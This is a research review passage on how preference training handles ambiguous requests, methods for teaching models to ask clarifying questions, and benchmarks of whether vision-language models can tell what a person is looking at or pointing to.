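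Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulations with artificial raters. Ordinary training never found the best behavior, while training that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three cases. In one of those three, the feedback was not enough to determine the answer according to the theory, so they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that small errors in B cause only small errors in the recovered values if the condition above holds.

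Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore suggest modeling what raters believe about a smaller number of features they care about. In an early experiment they mention, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rewarded the mistake. If the developers had known what the raters believed, they could have treated the approval as evidence that the raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

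Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs about what they saw vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show that a developer doesn't need an exact model of the raters' beliefs if a richer model can represent everything the exact one can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

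A model of labelers' beliefs would let a developer match each judgment to the situation the labeler had in mind. The assistant could then learn that people who have been playing with the ball usually want it. But the assistant would still need a way to find out whether the person now speaking has been playing with the ball.

### Learning a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy that needs no new data. Their distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the predicted probability that a beats b is

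P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In another version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. A wide range suggests that hidden context has a large effect on how good the response is.

They tested both versions on a dataset in which raters had judged some comparisons by how helpful the responses were and others by how harmless they were. The model was not told which standard applied. Harmful requests came mostly from one part of the dataset, so to keep the prompt from revealing the standard, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the other one. They then measured how much of the variation in value the responses themselves explained. In the version that used means and standard deviations, this was 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone,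 but only 53% for the mixture, which showed that the method had detected that information was missing.

The team also used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-value version did so in 13% of pairs when it used the bottom of each response's range as its score, and it was nearly as accurate about helpfulness (66% against 68%). When it used the average of the range, it scored the harmful response higher in 32% of pairs. The improvement therefore came from giving lower scores to responses whose value was uncertain.

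This kind of caution could also favor clarifying questions. In the ball example, the ten-value version can reproduce the votes exactly if the ball has a high value with probability 0.6 and a low value otherwise, the cup has the opposite probabilities, and asking has a fixed value in between. The ball then beats the cup 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Both objects can have a lower value than asking, so a cautious assistant would ask.

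Other ranges fit the same votes equally well. For example, asking could have a fixed middle value, and the ball could have that same value 80% of the time and a slightly higher one 20% of the time. Only the cup's value would vary widely. The ball would then never be worse than asking, so a cautious assistant would have no reason to ask. Even if the model learned the right ranges, any value for asking between the two extremes would fit the votes equally well. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method can estimate the true range accurately.

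### What more comparisons cannot fix

All these problems would remain even with unlimited data. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the 60:40 split more precisely, but they wouldn't show which speakers want the cup or how much anyone minds being asked.

Work since 2025 has made these limits more precise. Shirali and colleagues prove that if people's preferences differ, no method can always learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average value. They also prove that standard estimation methods can't reliably learn how much people's preferences vary, which is a problem for distributional methods too.

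Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much worse off this can leave people. They assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, which run from 0 to 1, so people's mistakes give some information about how strongly they feel. If people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst case in which people could have received about 2.5 times as much value on average.

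Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to ordinary preference learning, is designed to find a mix of responses that does as well as possible in head-to-head votes. It achieves the best possible guarantee in this setting. But a system trained this way would still fetch the ball in the two-object example, because the ball wins each of its votes by 60 to 40.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider what a developer can conclude when raters split evenly between two responses. The raters may be choosing at random, they may form two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or they may have no preference. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference, and asking the same person twice shows whether the disagreement is stable.

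With the ball and the cup, two randomly chosen speakers disagree 48% of the time. This disagreement is stable if each speaker gives the same answer every time, and noise if speakers also contradict themselves 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues suggest that developers average out noise, personalize the model when disagreement is stable, and collect more information or abstain when many people have no preference. In simulations built to match their theory, choosing reliably among these three actions required both kinds of extra data.

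Shirali and colleagues also find that linking two judgments by the same person is enough to improve on direct preference optimization. In a more demanding test, they simulated three types of rater with different preferences about length and trained Llama-3-8B only on labels that all three agreed on. This raised the reward model's agreement with the average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%.

These methods work best when the hidden context is a lasting fact about a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose mostly wealthy users don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A student's income will probably be much the same next week, so linking that student's judgments reveals something useful. But someone who asks for "it" may want the ball this afternoon and the cup at breakfast. If a developer links these two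 judgments without recording the situation, the speaker seems inconsistent, and a developer who followed the advice for noise would average the judgments. Repeated judgments would reveal the difference only if both came from the same occasion and the developer recorded which occasion that was.

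## Experiments on raters, training and clarifying questions

### Giving raters the missing context

Someone asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" and a rater has to choose between two answers. The answer that praises antioxidants and alertness may look better, but it could be bad advice for a person with high blood pressure. If hidden context matters as much in practice as it can in theory, raters who know the person has high blood pressure should judge the answers differently from raters who don't.

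Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave raters this kind of context in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They first had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets for comparing models. About 18% lacked information that any useful answer would need ("What is the best team in the league?"), and 76% were open-ended. Language models then wrote follow-up questions with possible answers for the underspecified queries, such as "Do you have hypertension?" with the answer "Yes", producing about nine pairs per query on average.

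Raters compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the raters nor the models had the context. In the second, only the raters had it, and in the third, both did. For each pair of models in each condition, three raters compared the responses to each of 100 queries.

On average, 66–71% of a query's raters agreed with the majority when no context was given. The share rose to 71–75% when raters saw the context and to 74–76% when the models saw it too, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Even the higher figures are low, since three raters choosing at random would average 75% if they never called a tie and 63% if they called one a third of the time.

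The table shows the percentage of queries on which most raters preferred each model. The remaining queries were ties.

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40–49 | 59–38 | 39–54 |
| Raters only | 41–51 | 46–36 | 37–50 |
| Raters and models | 53–33 | 56–24 | 49–34 |

Giving context to the human raters alone never changed which model won. The winner changed in two of the three pairs, but only when the models also had the context and so wrote different responses. Those reversals probably reflect differences in how well the models use context more than raters having been misled without it. When language models were the judges, giving context to the judges alone changed the winner in all three pairs. Each result for human raters comes from fewer than 100 queries, so the experiment could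 have missed a modest effect of context on them.

The procedure may also have raised agreement by giving raters a shared checklist, since those who saw the context began by checking each response against every follow-up answer. The contexts were also invented, so raters learned about a plausible coffee drinker rather than the person who had typed the question.

Malaviya and colleagues also studied which users a model's answers suit when it knows nothing about them. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's answers as most relevant to people who were Western, young or middle-aged, and on middle or high incomes. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the finding about income is tentative.

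### Finding the context and judging within it

A reward model can misjudge the responses to "Can you get it for me?" in two ways. It can be wrong about what the speaker has probably been doing, or about what someone who has been doing that would want. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, prove that the model's total error is at most the sum of these two errors. Let Δ be how much better one response is than another on average, Δ(z) how much better it is in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. With hats marking the model's estimates,

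|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

Suppose fetching the ball is better than fetching the cup by 1 after a ball game and worse by 1 after tea, and that 60% of requests follow a ball game and the rest follow tea. The ball is then better by 0.2 on average. A model that has the right values for both situations but assigns a probability of 90% to the ball game will estimate 0.8. This error of 0.6 comes from the second sum, and recording the situation would remove it. A model that has the right percentages but rates the cup as better by only 0.5 after tea will estimate 0.4. That error of 0.2 comes from the first sum, so it would remain even if the situation were recorded.

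To measure the error within a context separately, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset in which the better response depends entirely on the context, so a model that doesn't see the context can only guess. In one item, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better if the student is taking a nutrition class, and one about sales and supply chains is better if the student is entering a business competition.

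When the context stated outright what the response should do, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time. When the context described the student's circumstances instead, GPT-4 Turbo scored 75% and Llama 3 70B scored 81%, while people scored 95% on a sample of 100. The models evidently had some trouble inferring what a person would want from their situation. Training on other items from the same dataset raised a much smaller model's score to 96%. On another team's dataset, the trained model scored 79%, compared with 68% for the model it was based on.

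Some models also ignored context that should have been decisive. Pitis and colleagues told the models that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B still preferred the normally better response 87% of the time.

They then tried 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses to their own prompts. Nobody had recorded the voters' situations, so GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. With these contexts, the trained model's agreement with the voters rose only from 77% to 78%. It rose to 91% when GPT-4 had also seen how each person voted, but that figure is partly circular, because a context written to explain a vote can reveal the vote. The small gain when GPT-4 hadn't seen the votes is what one would expect if prompts often don't reveal the situation they came from.

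GPT-4 inferred a profile of each of five invented users from 32 of their choices. These profiles raised the trained model's agreement with the users' other choices from 53% to 76%, compared with 80% when it had the true profiles. Like linking a person's judgments, however, this method captures lasting tastes rather than the person's situation at the time.

### Authors and their readers

To find out how often raters misjudge what a writer meant, researchers have to ask the writer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, did this for emotions. They had 123 social media users upload 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or mark it as neutral. Six other people and five language models then labeled each post. Three of the people matched the author in age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of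 these.

The team scored the majority's labels with F1, which combines the share of the author's labels that readers found with the share of the readers' labels that the author also chose, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over the emotions, similar readers scored 0.32, dissimilar readers 0.28 and the models 0.40. The models found half of the authors' labels, while similar readers found 29%. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

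Readers did best when the author named the feeling or wrote something like "thank you". They did badly with posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other posts they misread came from Reddit threads, and they hadn't seen the rest of the thread. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, but still often disagreed with the authors.

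These scores are a poor guide to how often raters misread requests. With 28 options, some as close as joy and excitement, a reader can understand a post fairly well and still score badly. Li and colleagues also suspect that some posters labeled their own posts carelessly. More importantly, someone who introduces a pet dove isn't asking readers to work out three emotions. People who make requests want to be understood and usually choose their words accordingly, so raters probably do much better with ordinary requests. The scores are most relevant to requests like "can you fix the intro?", where the reader has missed an earlier exchange, much as the readers of the Reddit posts had. A direct test would be to have the people who wrote the prompts choose between responses, then compare their choices with those of hired labelers.

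### What preference training does to grounding acts

Raters usually judge a question before anyone has answered it. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied whether training on such judgments changes how models check understanding. They counted three kinds of grounding act: clarifying questions, acknowledgments such as "I see", and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the listener has already understood.

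The tests of training used online conversations between people seeking emotional support and people providing it. At each of the supporter's turns, a model received everything said so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the model's message and the one the human supporter had written.

Counting grounding acts isn't enough, because a model that asked a question at every turn would score well and be very irritating. The team therefore also measured whether the model used them at the same points as the person did, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

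κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the person and the model each ask a follow-up question in 28% of their turns. If they chose those turns independently, they would both ask or both not ask about 60% of the time. If they match 80% of the time instead, κ is about 0.5. In a comparison between people, κ averaged about 0.38, so people also differ a good deal over when to ask.

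GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% of turns, compared with 28% for the human supporters, and its κ for these questions was 0.12. It never asked a clarifying question, whereas the supporters asked one in 3% of turns.

To see where the difference comes from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model. They began with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and saved ten copies along the way. Across these copies, κ showed no relation to the amount of training. They then trained the copy with the highest κ using direct preference optimization and saved ten more. κ declined as this training went on. Its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifying questions, an average of −0.79.

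These correlations show that the decline was fairly steady, but not that it was large. Shaikh and colleagues also report results for one Mistral model with instruction tuning only and one with preference training as well. With preference training, κ fell from 0.18 to 0.15 for follow-up questions and from 0.27 to 0.19 for acknowledgments, though the margins of error overlap. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, but acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. In this comparison, preference training made the timing of grounding acts less like a person's without making them rarer overall. The choice of starting point may also have contributed to the decline, because the copy with the highest κ probably scored a little high by chance, though that would explain an early drop better than a steady decline.

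Shaikh and colleagues strengthened the result by also testing versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on judgments from real people. On average, κ was 39% lower after PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and 42.5% lower after direct preference optimization. Grounding acts also became rarer, by 7% and 12% respectively.

The preference data are a plausible cause of the decline. In UltraFeedback, the machine-generated dataset used to train the Mistral model, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. This fits the Borda account of why guessing can beat asking. But the link is unproven, because the count includes questions of every kind, even a closing offer of further help, and the team didn't retrain the model on data where questions were equally common in preferred and rejected responses.

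Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate didn't solve the problem. The model asked follow-up questions in 42% of turns, far more than the human supporters did, but its κ for these questions rose to only 0.26. Its few clarifying questions came at the right moments no more often than chance.

Shaikh and colleagues ran their classifications in 2023, and the models they tested are now several generations old, so their figures provide little evidence of how often current models respond with questions. The incentive they describe would still apply wherever developers reward a reply without seeing what it leads to.

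### Rewarding the answer that follows

One remedy is to reward a question according to the answer it makes possible. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral 7B using two other models. One played an invented user, such as an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes who wants to prepare for a job interview. The other, GPT-4, read the user's life story and wrote an ideal answer for that user. Mistral received only the request and could ask up to three questions.

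For each combination of user and request, Mistral held ten conversations with the simulated user. The team kept the conversation that led the original Mistral model to assign the highest probability to the ideal answer, and trained on it. They used 500 requests in all and repeated the process up to three times. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's in 72% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement.

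Better questions seem to account for only part of this gain. When the original model wrote the final answers after reading the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell back to 50%. Much of the improvement apparently came from learning to use what the user had said.

Two variations went wrong. When the team trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it to reproduce GPT-4's ideal answers, it began making up details about the user, because those answers drew on a life story that the questions had only partly uncovered. Training a model on answers from someone who knows more than it does can evidently teach it to act as if it had that knowledge.

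*TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) trains the model to prefer the best of the ten conversations to the worst. The trained model won 83% of comparisons with the original, while STaR-GATE won 74% in the same test. GPT-4 was again the judge, and TO-GATE's win rate was 90% when GPT-4 read the two answers in one order and 76% in the other. Averaging the two orders should cancel most of this bias, but GPT-4 had also written the ideal answers, so both methods trained the model toward answers like the judge's own.

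Other methods show the judge more of the conversation. A labeler shown only the question "Which one?" sees a delay, but one who also sees the reply "the cup" and the cup arriving can compare outcomes. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. Zhang, Knox and Choi generate preference labels by simulating the turns that would follow each response, and a system called CollabLLM includes later turns in its rewards.

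### Information and the value of asking

Labels from simulated turns are binary, as Li, Wu and Meng (2026) note in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. They show which response was better but not how much a question helped. The method these three propose, CIGAsk, gives each question its own reward, based on how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer:

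information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply to a clarifying question raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The copy of the model that calculates this gain has to stay fixed. When the model being trained calculated its own gains, it asked clarifying questions about only 23% of ambiguous queries and its answers got much worse.

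CIGAsk also uses labels that mark each training query as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The team tested each part of the reward on questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table covers two years. GPT-4o played the user and knew which year was meant. The answer score measures how closely the wording of the model's answer matches the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect match.

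| What training rewarded | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Correct answers and information gain | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Correct answers and the ambiguity bonus | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| All three | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The model learned to ask clarifying questions mostly from the explicit bonus. Rewarding correct answers did little to teach it to ask, even though a simulated user was there to reply. Before this training, the same model scored 0.31 when it always answered immediately and 0.48 when a prompt let it choose whether to ask. Given that choice, it asked about clear queries more often than ambiguous ones.

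The full method asks clarifying questions too often for some uses. Only 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test questions have the same mix, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions concerned queries that were already clear. It asked them much less often on two sets of general knowledge questions, about 6% and 9% of the time. Training took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors, and all the results come from a single training run.

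The labels are a deeper limitation for requests that depend on a shared situation. An annotator can see that a table has two columns and that a question names no year, but may find "put it back where it was" clear when an assistant that has just arrived would not know what to do.

A question can also be informative without being useful. Huang and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help with the choice, while asking when they need to arrive does. CLEAT therefore estimates the value of asking itself:

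value of a question = average result after asking it − average result if the agent carries on without it

In the earlier example with the ball and the cup, the value of asking "Which one?" is 0.2, or −0.1 if people find the question more annoying. CLEAT estimates this value by replaying the same moment in a conversation with the same simulated user, usually three times with a question and twice without. A small additional network learns to predict the difference, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero.

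A question's value also depends on the agent, since an agent that ignores the reply gains nothing by asking. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating the estimates while they train the agent. This dependence on the agent fits the STaR-GATE result, in which the original model gained little from better conversations.

Qwen3-4B, another small open model, was trained with CLEAT and tested on a set of vague and fully specified instructions. It judged correctly whether to ask a clarifying question in 83.95% of cases, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model. The best alternative, training on demonstrations, reached 77.5%, and training that rewarded only the final result reached 66.1%. On simulated travel planning, CLEAT scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, but some of its leads were tiny,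 including 24.9% against 24.2% on telephone support tasks.

Although the trained agent had learned when to ask questions, it obtained every missing detail in only 35% of the tasks on another test with missing information. It answered 48% of the tasks correctly. Training also takes a lot of computation, since it ran on two H100 processors and a full run could involve about 9,600 simulated continuations.

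### Simulated users and real ones

STaR-GATE, TO-GATE, CIGAsk and CLEAT all produced their gains with simulated users. A simulated user answers each question from a written goal or life story, so the missing information already exists in words. Real people may not know what they want until they see a draft. They may also misunderstand the question, answer a different one, or give up.

STaR-GATE's win rate peaked at 65% and 62% when two other models played the user, down from 72% with the model it had trained with. It still improved on the original model, but it had partly adapted to the simulated user from its training. People probably differ from any of these models more than the models differ from each other.

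Simulations also don't show how much people mind being asked questions. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question only if the test specifies one. A question can still use up one of a limited number of turns, but it doesn't annoy anyone. Developers could measure the annoyance in trials with people and add it to the calculation, but they couldn't train on live conversations in the same way because they can't return a person to the same point in a conversation five times.

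Andukuri and colleagues describe an earlier method called GATE, in which a language model asks users about their preferences instead of having them write everything into a prompt. Answering the questions took users less effort than writing a prompt, and the results were as good or better. This gives some reason for optimism, but GATE prompts a model to ask questions rather than training it to, so it doesn't show that the gains from training carry over to people.

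Requests that rest on shared experience may be the hardest case for clarifying questions. The simulated astrophysicist has never told the assistant about her work, so she has no reason to be surprised when it asks. The parent who points at the backpack expects her daughter to know what she means, so "What would you like me to do with it?" might annoy the parent even though it would get the right answer. Trials with real users would need to include requests like the parent's and record how people react to the question as well as whether they get what they wanted.

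## Tests of whether models can tell what a person is looking at

Someone who points at a cup and says "Can you get it for me?" may be irritated by the reply "Which one?" An assistant that can see where the person is pointing or looking might not have to ask. Some smart glasses, for example, film what is in front of the wearer, but the model still has to work out which of the things in view the wearer means.

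### Heads and eyes

For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table and looking at one of two to four objects. In some, he turned his head freely. In others, he faced one object and looked either at it or, moving only his eyes, at another. The researchers then asked vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to choose from a list which object he was looking at.

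| Accuracy when the man turned his head freely | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialized gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human figures come from 59 people who saw an earlier set of photographs, which Zhang and colleagues consider about equally hard. On that set, 94 of 111 vision-language models did not do significantly better than chance.

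When there were at least three objects on the table and the man faced one but looked at another, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object he was facing more often than the one he was looking at. The direction of his eyes had no detectable effect on their answers. It had some effect on GPT-4o's, but every model did better when his head and eyes pointed the same way. Even then, the models did worse than people, so relying on the head can't be the only problem. Using sharper images didn't improve GPT-5.2's performance.

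Zhang and colleagues suspect that models rely on head direction because of their training data. Photographs online seldom show people's eyes clearly, and the head usually points the same way as the eyes. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE on about 1,600 of their own photographs without changing its architecture. On other photographs in which the head and eyes pointed in different directions, its accuracy rose from 16% to 34%. On those in which the man had turned his head freely, it rose from 65% to 77%.

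The improvement makes data a plausible cause, but 34% is still poor. Guessing gives at least 25%, so the trained model beat guessing by at most nine points. It got 98% of its training photographs right, which suggests that it had partly memorized them. Gaze-LLE only locates gaze, so the same training might not help a general model like GPT-5.2.

In everyday scenes, the direction of someone's head often shows what they are looking at. Gaze-LLE performs about as well as people on GazeFollow, a standard collection of ordinary photographs, but it did much worse on the photographs in this test. A high score on GazeFollow is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell where someone's eyes are pointing. Several larger benchmarks draw on GazeFollow, so the same doubt applies to them.

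### Locating a gaze target and recognizing shared attention

*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these benchmarks, EyeVLM. In one task, a model marks the point in a picture where a person is looking. In another, it judges whether two people are looking at each other or sharing attention. The location error in the table is the average distance between the marked point and the true one, with the picture scaled to one unit wide and one unit high. The other two columns give F1 scores, where 1 is the best possible.

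| Model | Location error | Looking at each other | Sharing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS, a specialized gaze model | 0.096 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.211 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the task | 0.107 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The general models are far worse than the specialized one at locating what a person is looking at, but nearly as good at recognizing when two people are looking at each other. The EyeVLM team suggests this may be because a model can often judge mutual gaze from the social situation as a whole, without tracing anyone's line of sight.

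A model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67 on sharing attention, because half of the test pairs were sharing attention. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking score barely higher than that, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores lower before training.

Some of the error in locating gaze comes from the way models give their answers. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGF*, point out that vision-language models write coordinates as text, which is a poor format for exact positions. Their model instead uses its internal states to draw a map of likely gaze targets. In EyeVLM, a prompt with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning also reduced error, cutting Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 0.33 to 0.22. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested only had to pick an option from a list, so writing coordinates can't explain their failures. But Zhang and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning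 first, which may have lowered the scores.

### Training models to follow gaze

*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) turned GazeFollow into 489,000 questions and answers. When asked which of eight directions a person was looking in, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 85% after training on the dataset.

Training helped less with describing what the person was looking at, which matters more for understanding a request. Another model scored these descriptions, giving the trained model 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5. This small lead may be overstated, because the scoring model had also generated the dataset's questions and answers.

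*LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) compares a small, 2-billion-parameter model trained on 303,000 gaze questions with 33 other models. The trained model's average location error was 0.094, compared with 0.131 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best general model, and 0.176 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On multiple-choice questions about what someone was looking at, the trained model scored 76%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 61% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. But all three did about equally well at judging whether someone was making eye contact with the person wearing the camera (85%, 84% and 82%).

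When the team left the model's image-processing part unchanged during training, average error on older gaze benchmarks rose from 0.109 to 0.138. This fits the suspicion that ordinary training doesn't teach models to notice the visual details that reveal gaze. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to general models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.194 here but 0.131 in EyeVLM, where the prompt included worked examples and the position of the person's head. The two benchmarks also use partly different images.

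Some questions in *LookAnything* describe a person in words that fit several people in the picture, so the model should decline to answer. On these questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.05 out of 1, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.62, and the trained model scored 0.81. Low scores here are also a concern for underspecified requests, since a model has to detect that a description fits several things before it can ask which one the speaker means.

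Tang and colleagues also ran their model on a humanoid robot, where it marked what people in shopping scenes were looking at. They present this as a demonstration and don't report a success rate.

These benchmarks test several fairly recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6, but the newest Claude model they test is Claude 4 Opus. None covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest OpenAI model tested on the photographs that separate eye direction from head direction is GPT-5.2, so later models may be better at using the eyes to tell where someone is looking.

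### Seeing from the user's side

Smart glasses put the camera on the user's head, so the model receives roughly the user's view. It gets no data about the user's eyes unless the glasses also track them.

*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a record of the camera wearer's gaze helps models answer questions about first-person videos. The videos showed activities such as cooking and card games, and each question, such as "Why did I shuffle the cards while playing?", had five possible answers. A map of where the wearer had looked raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 60.5% to 66.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 51% to 57%. GPT-4o mini gained less than two points. People who saw the gaze marked on the video scored 84%.

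The gaze record has to come from an eye tracker. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy rose by only one point when it used its own estimates of the wearer's gaze from the video. Even eye-tracker data didn't help when the wearer moved abruptly, and a stray glance could lead a model to the wrong object.

The benefit of gaze may also be smaller than these figures suggest. A language model wrote the questions with access to the gaze record, and some of them ask about gaze directly. Peng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on about 500 of the questions and tested it on videos from other sources. It scored 69.5% without gaze records, slightly more than the roughly 67% that Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored on the same videos with them. The small model may have learned to infer attention from the video, or what correct answers to such questions tend to look like.

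Pointing is a more deliberate signal than gaze, but models often misread it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, combined simulated scenes with pictures that eight volunteers took with smart glasses while pointing at objects. People answered 96% of the questions about these objects correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3 Pro, 59% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 30% for guessing. The models often chose an object that was eye-catching or close to the hand instead of following the line of the finger. Training on simulated scenes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the real pictures from 58% to 72%, the same score Gemini 3 Pro reached without such training.

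More training examples aren't always enough for a model to tell what a person is pointing at. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short videos from Ray-Ban smart glasses, with questions such as "What is this?" GPT-5 identified the object 76% of the time, but scored only 54% when it had to keep track of several pointing gestures in order. Training InternVL3-8B on about 18,000 questions raised its accuracy at identifying objects from 66% to only 68%. It reached 75% when the team also gave it the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand. Writing those positions into the prompt as text had no effect, so the model needed them in a form it could learn to use.

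Most of these tests use only what the person is doing around the time of the question. *Revisiting put-that-there, context aware window interactions via LLMs* (2025) describes a system that also records where the user has recently looked, so that a language model can interpret "put that there". Such a record could help a model interpret "Can you get it for me?" if the speaker had been looking at the ball a minute earlier.

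### From the object to what the user wants

A model that identifies the right object has inferred the user's referential intention, but it may still fail to infer what the user wants done with the object. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a person selects a part by looking or pointing at it, and a robot picks it up and puts it in place. The robot doesn't need to infer the person's social intention, because the designers assigned an action to each part in advance. According to *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), assistants have mostly used gaze to identify what the user is referring to.

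Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, tested whether models can go further and infer a person's goal from their situation. They had 348 people wear camera glasses and act out everyday situations from scripts. In one, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and then faces a different kind of item. The model has to guess that the wearer wants to look up whether the second item can go in too.

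With four similar goals to choose from, people picked the right one 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. Models did much worse when they had to state the goal without options. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 1 means very relevant and 0.5 means borderline. Another model assigned these scores, and it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

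Adding a transcript of what the wearer said improved the stated goals by up to 30% in situations where speech mattered. Simulated phone data, such as calendars and messages, and summaries of the wearer's earlier recordings helped less, apparently because most of this material was irrelevant. When the team supplied only the relevant earlier recording, scores rose by up to another 5.6%. The scripts may have made the task easier than it would be in real life, since participants were acting out assigned goals.

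These results support giving an assistant more information about the situation, but they don't show how much gaze would add, because Veerabadran and colleagues didn't include it. Peng and colleagues did include gaze, but they asked about what the wearer had seen and done, not what the wearer wanted from an assistant. *Gaze2HOI* (2026) comes closer by using gaze to predict what each of the wearer's hands is about to do, though even a correct prediction wouldn't show whether the wearer wants help.

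### Gaze without joint attention

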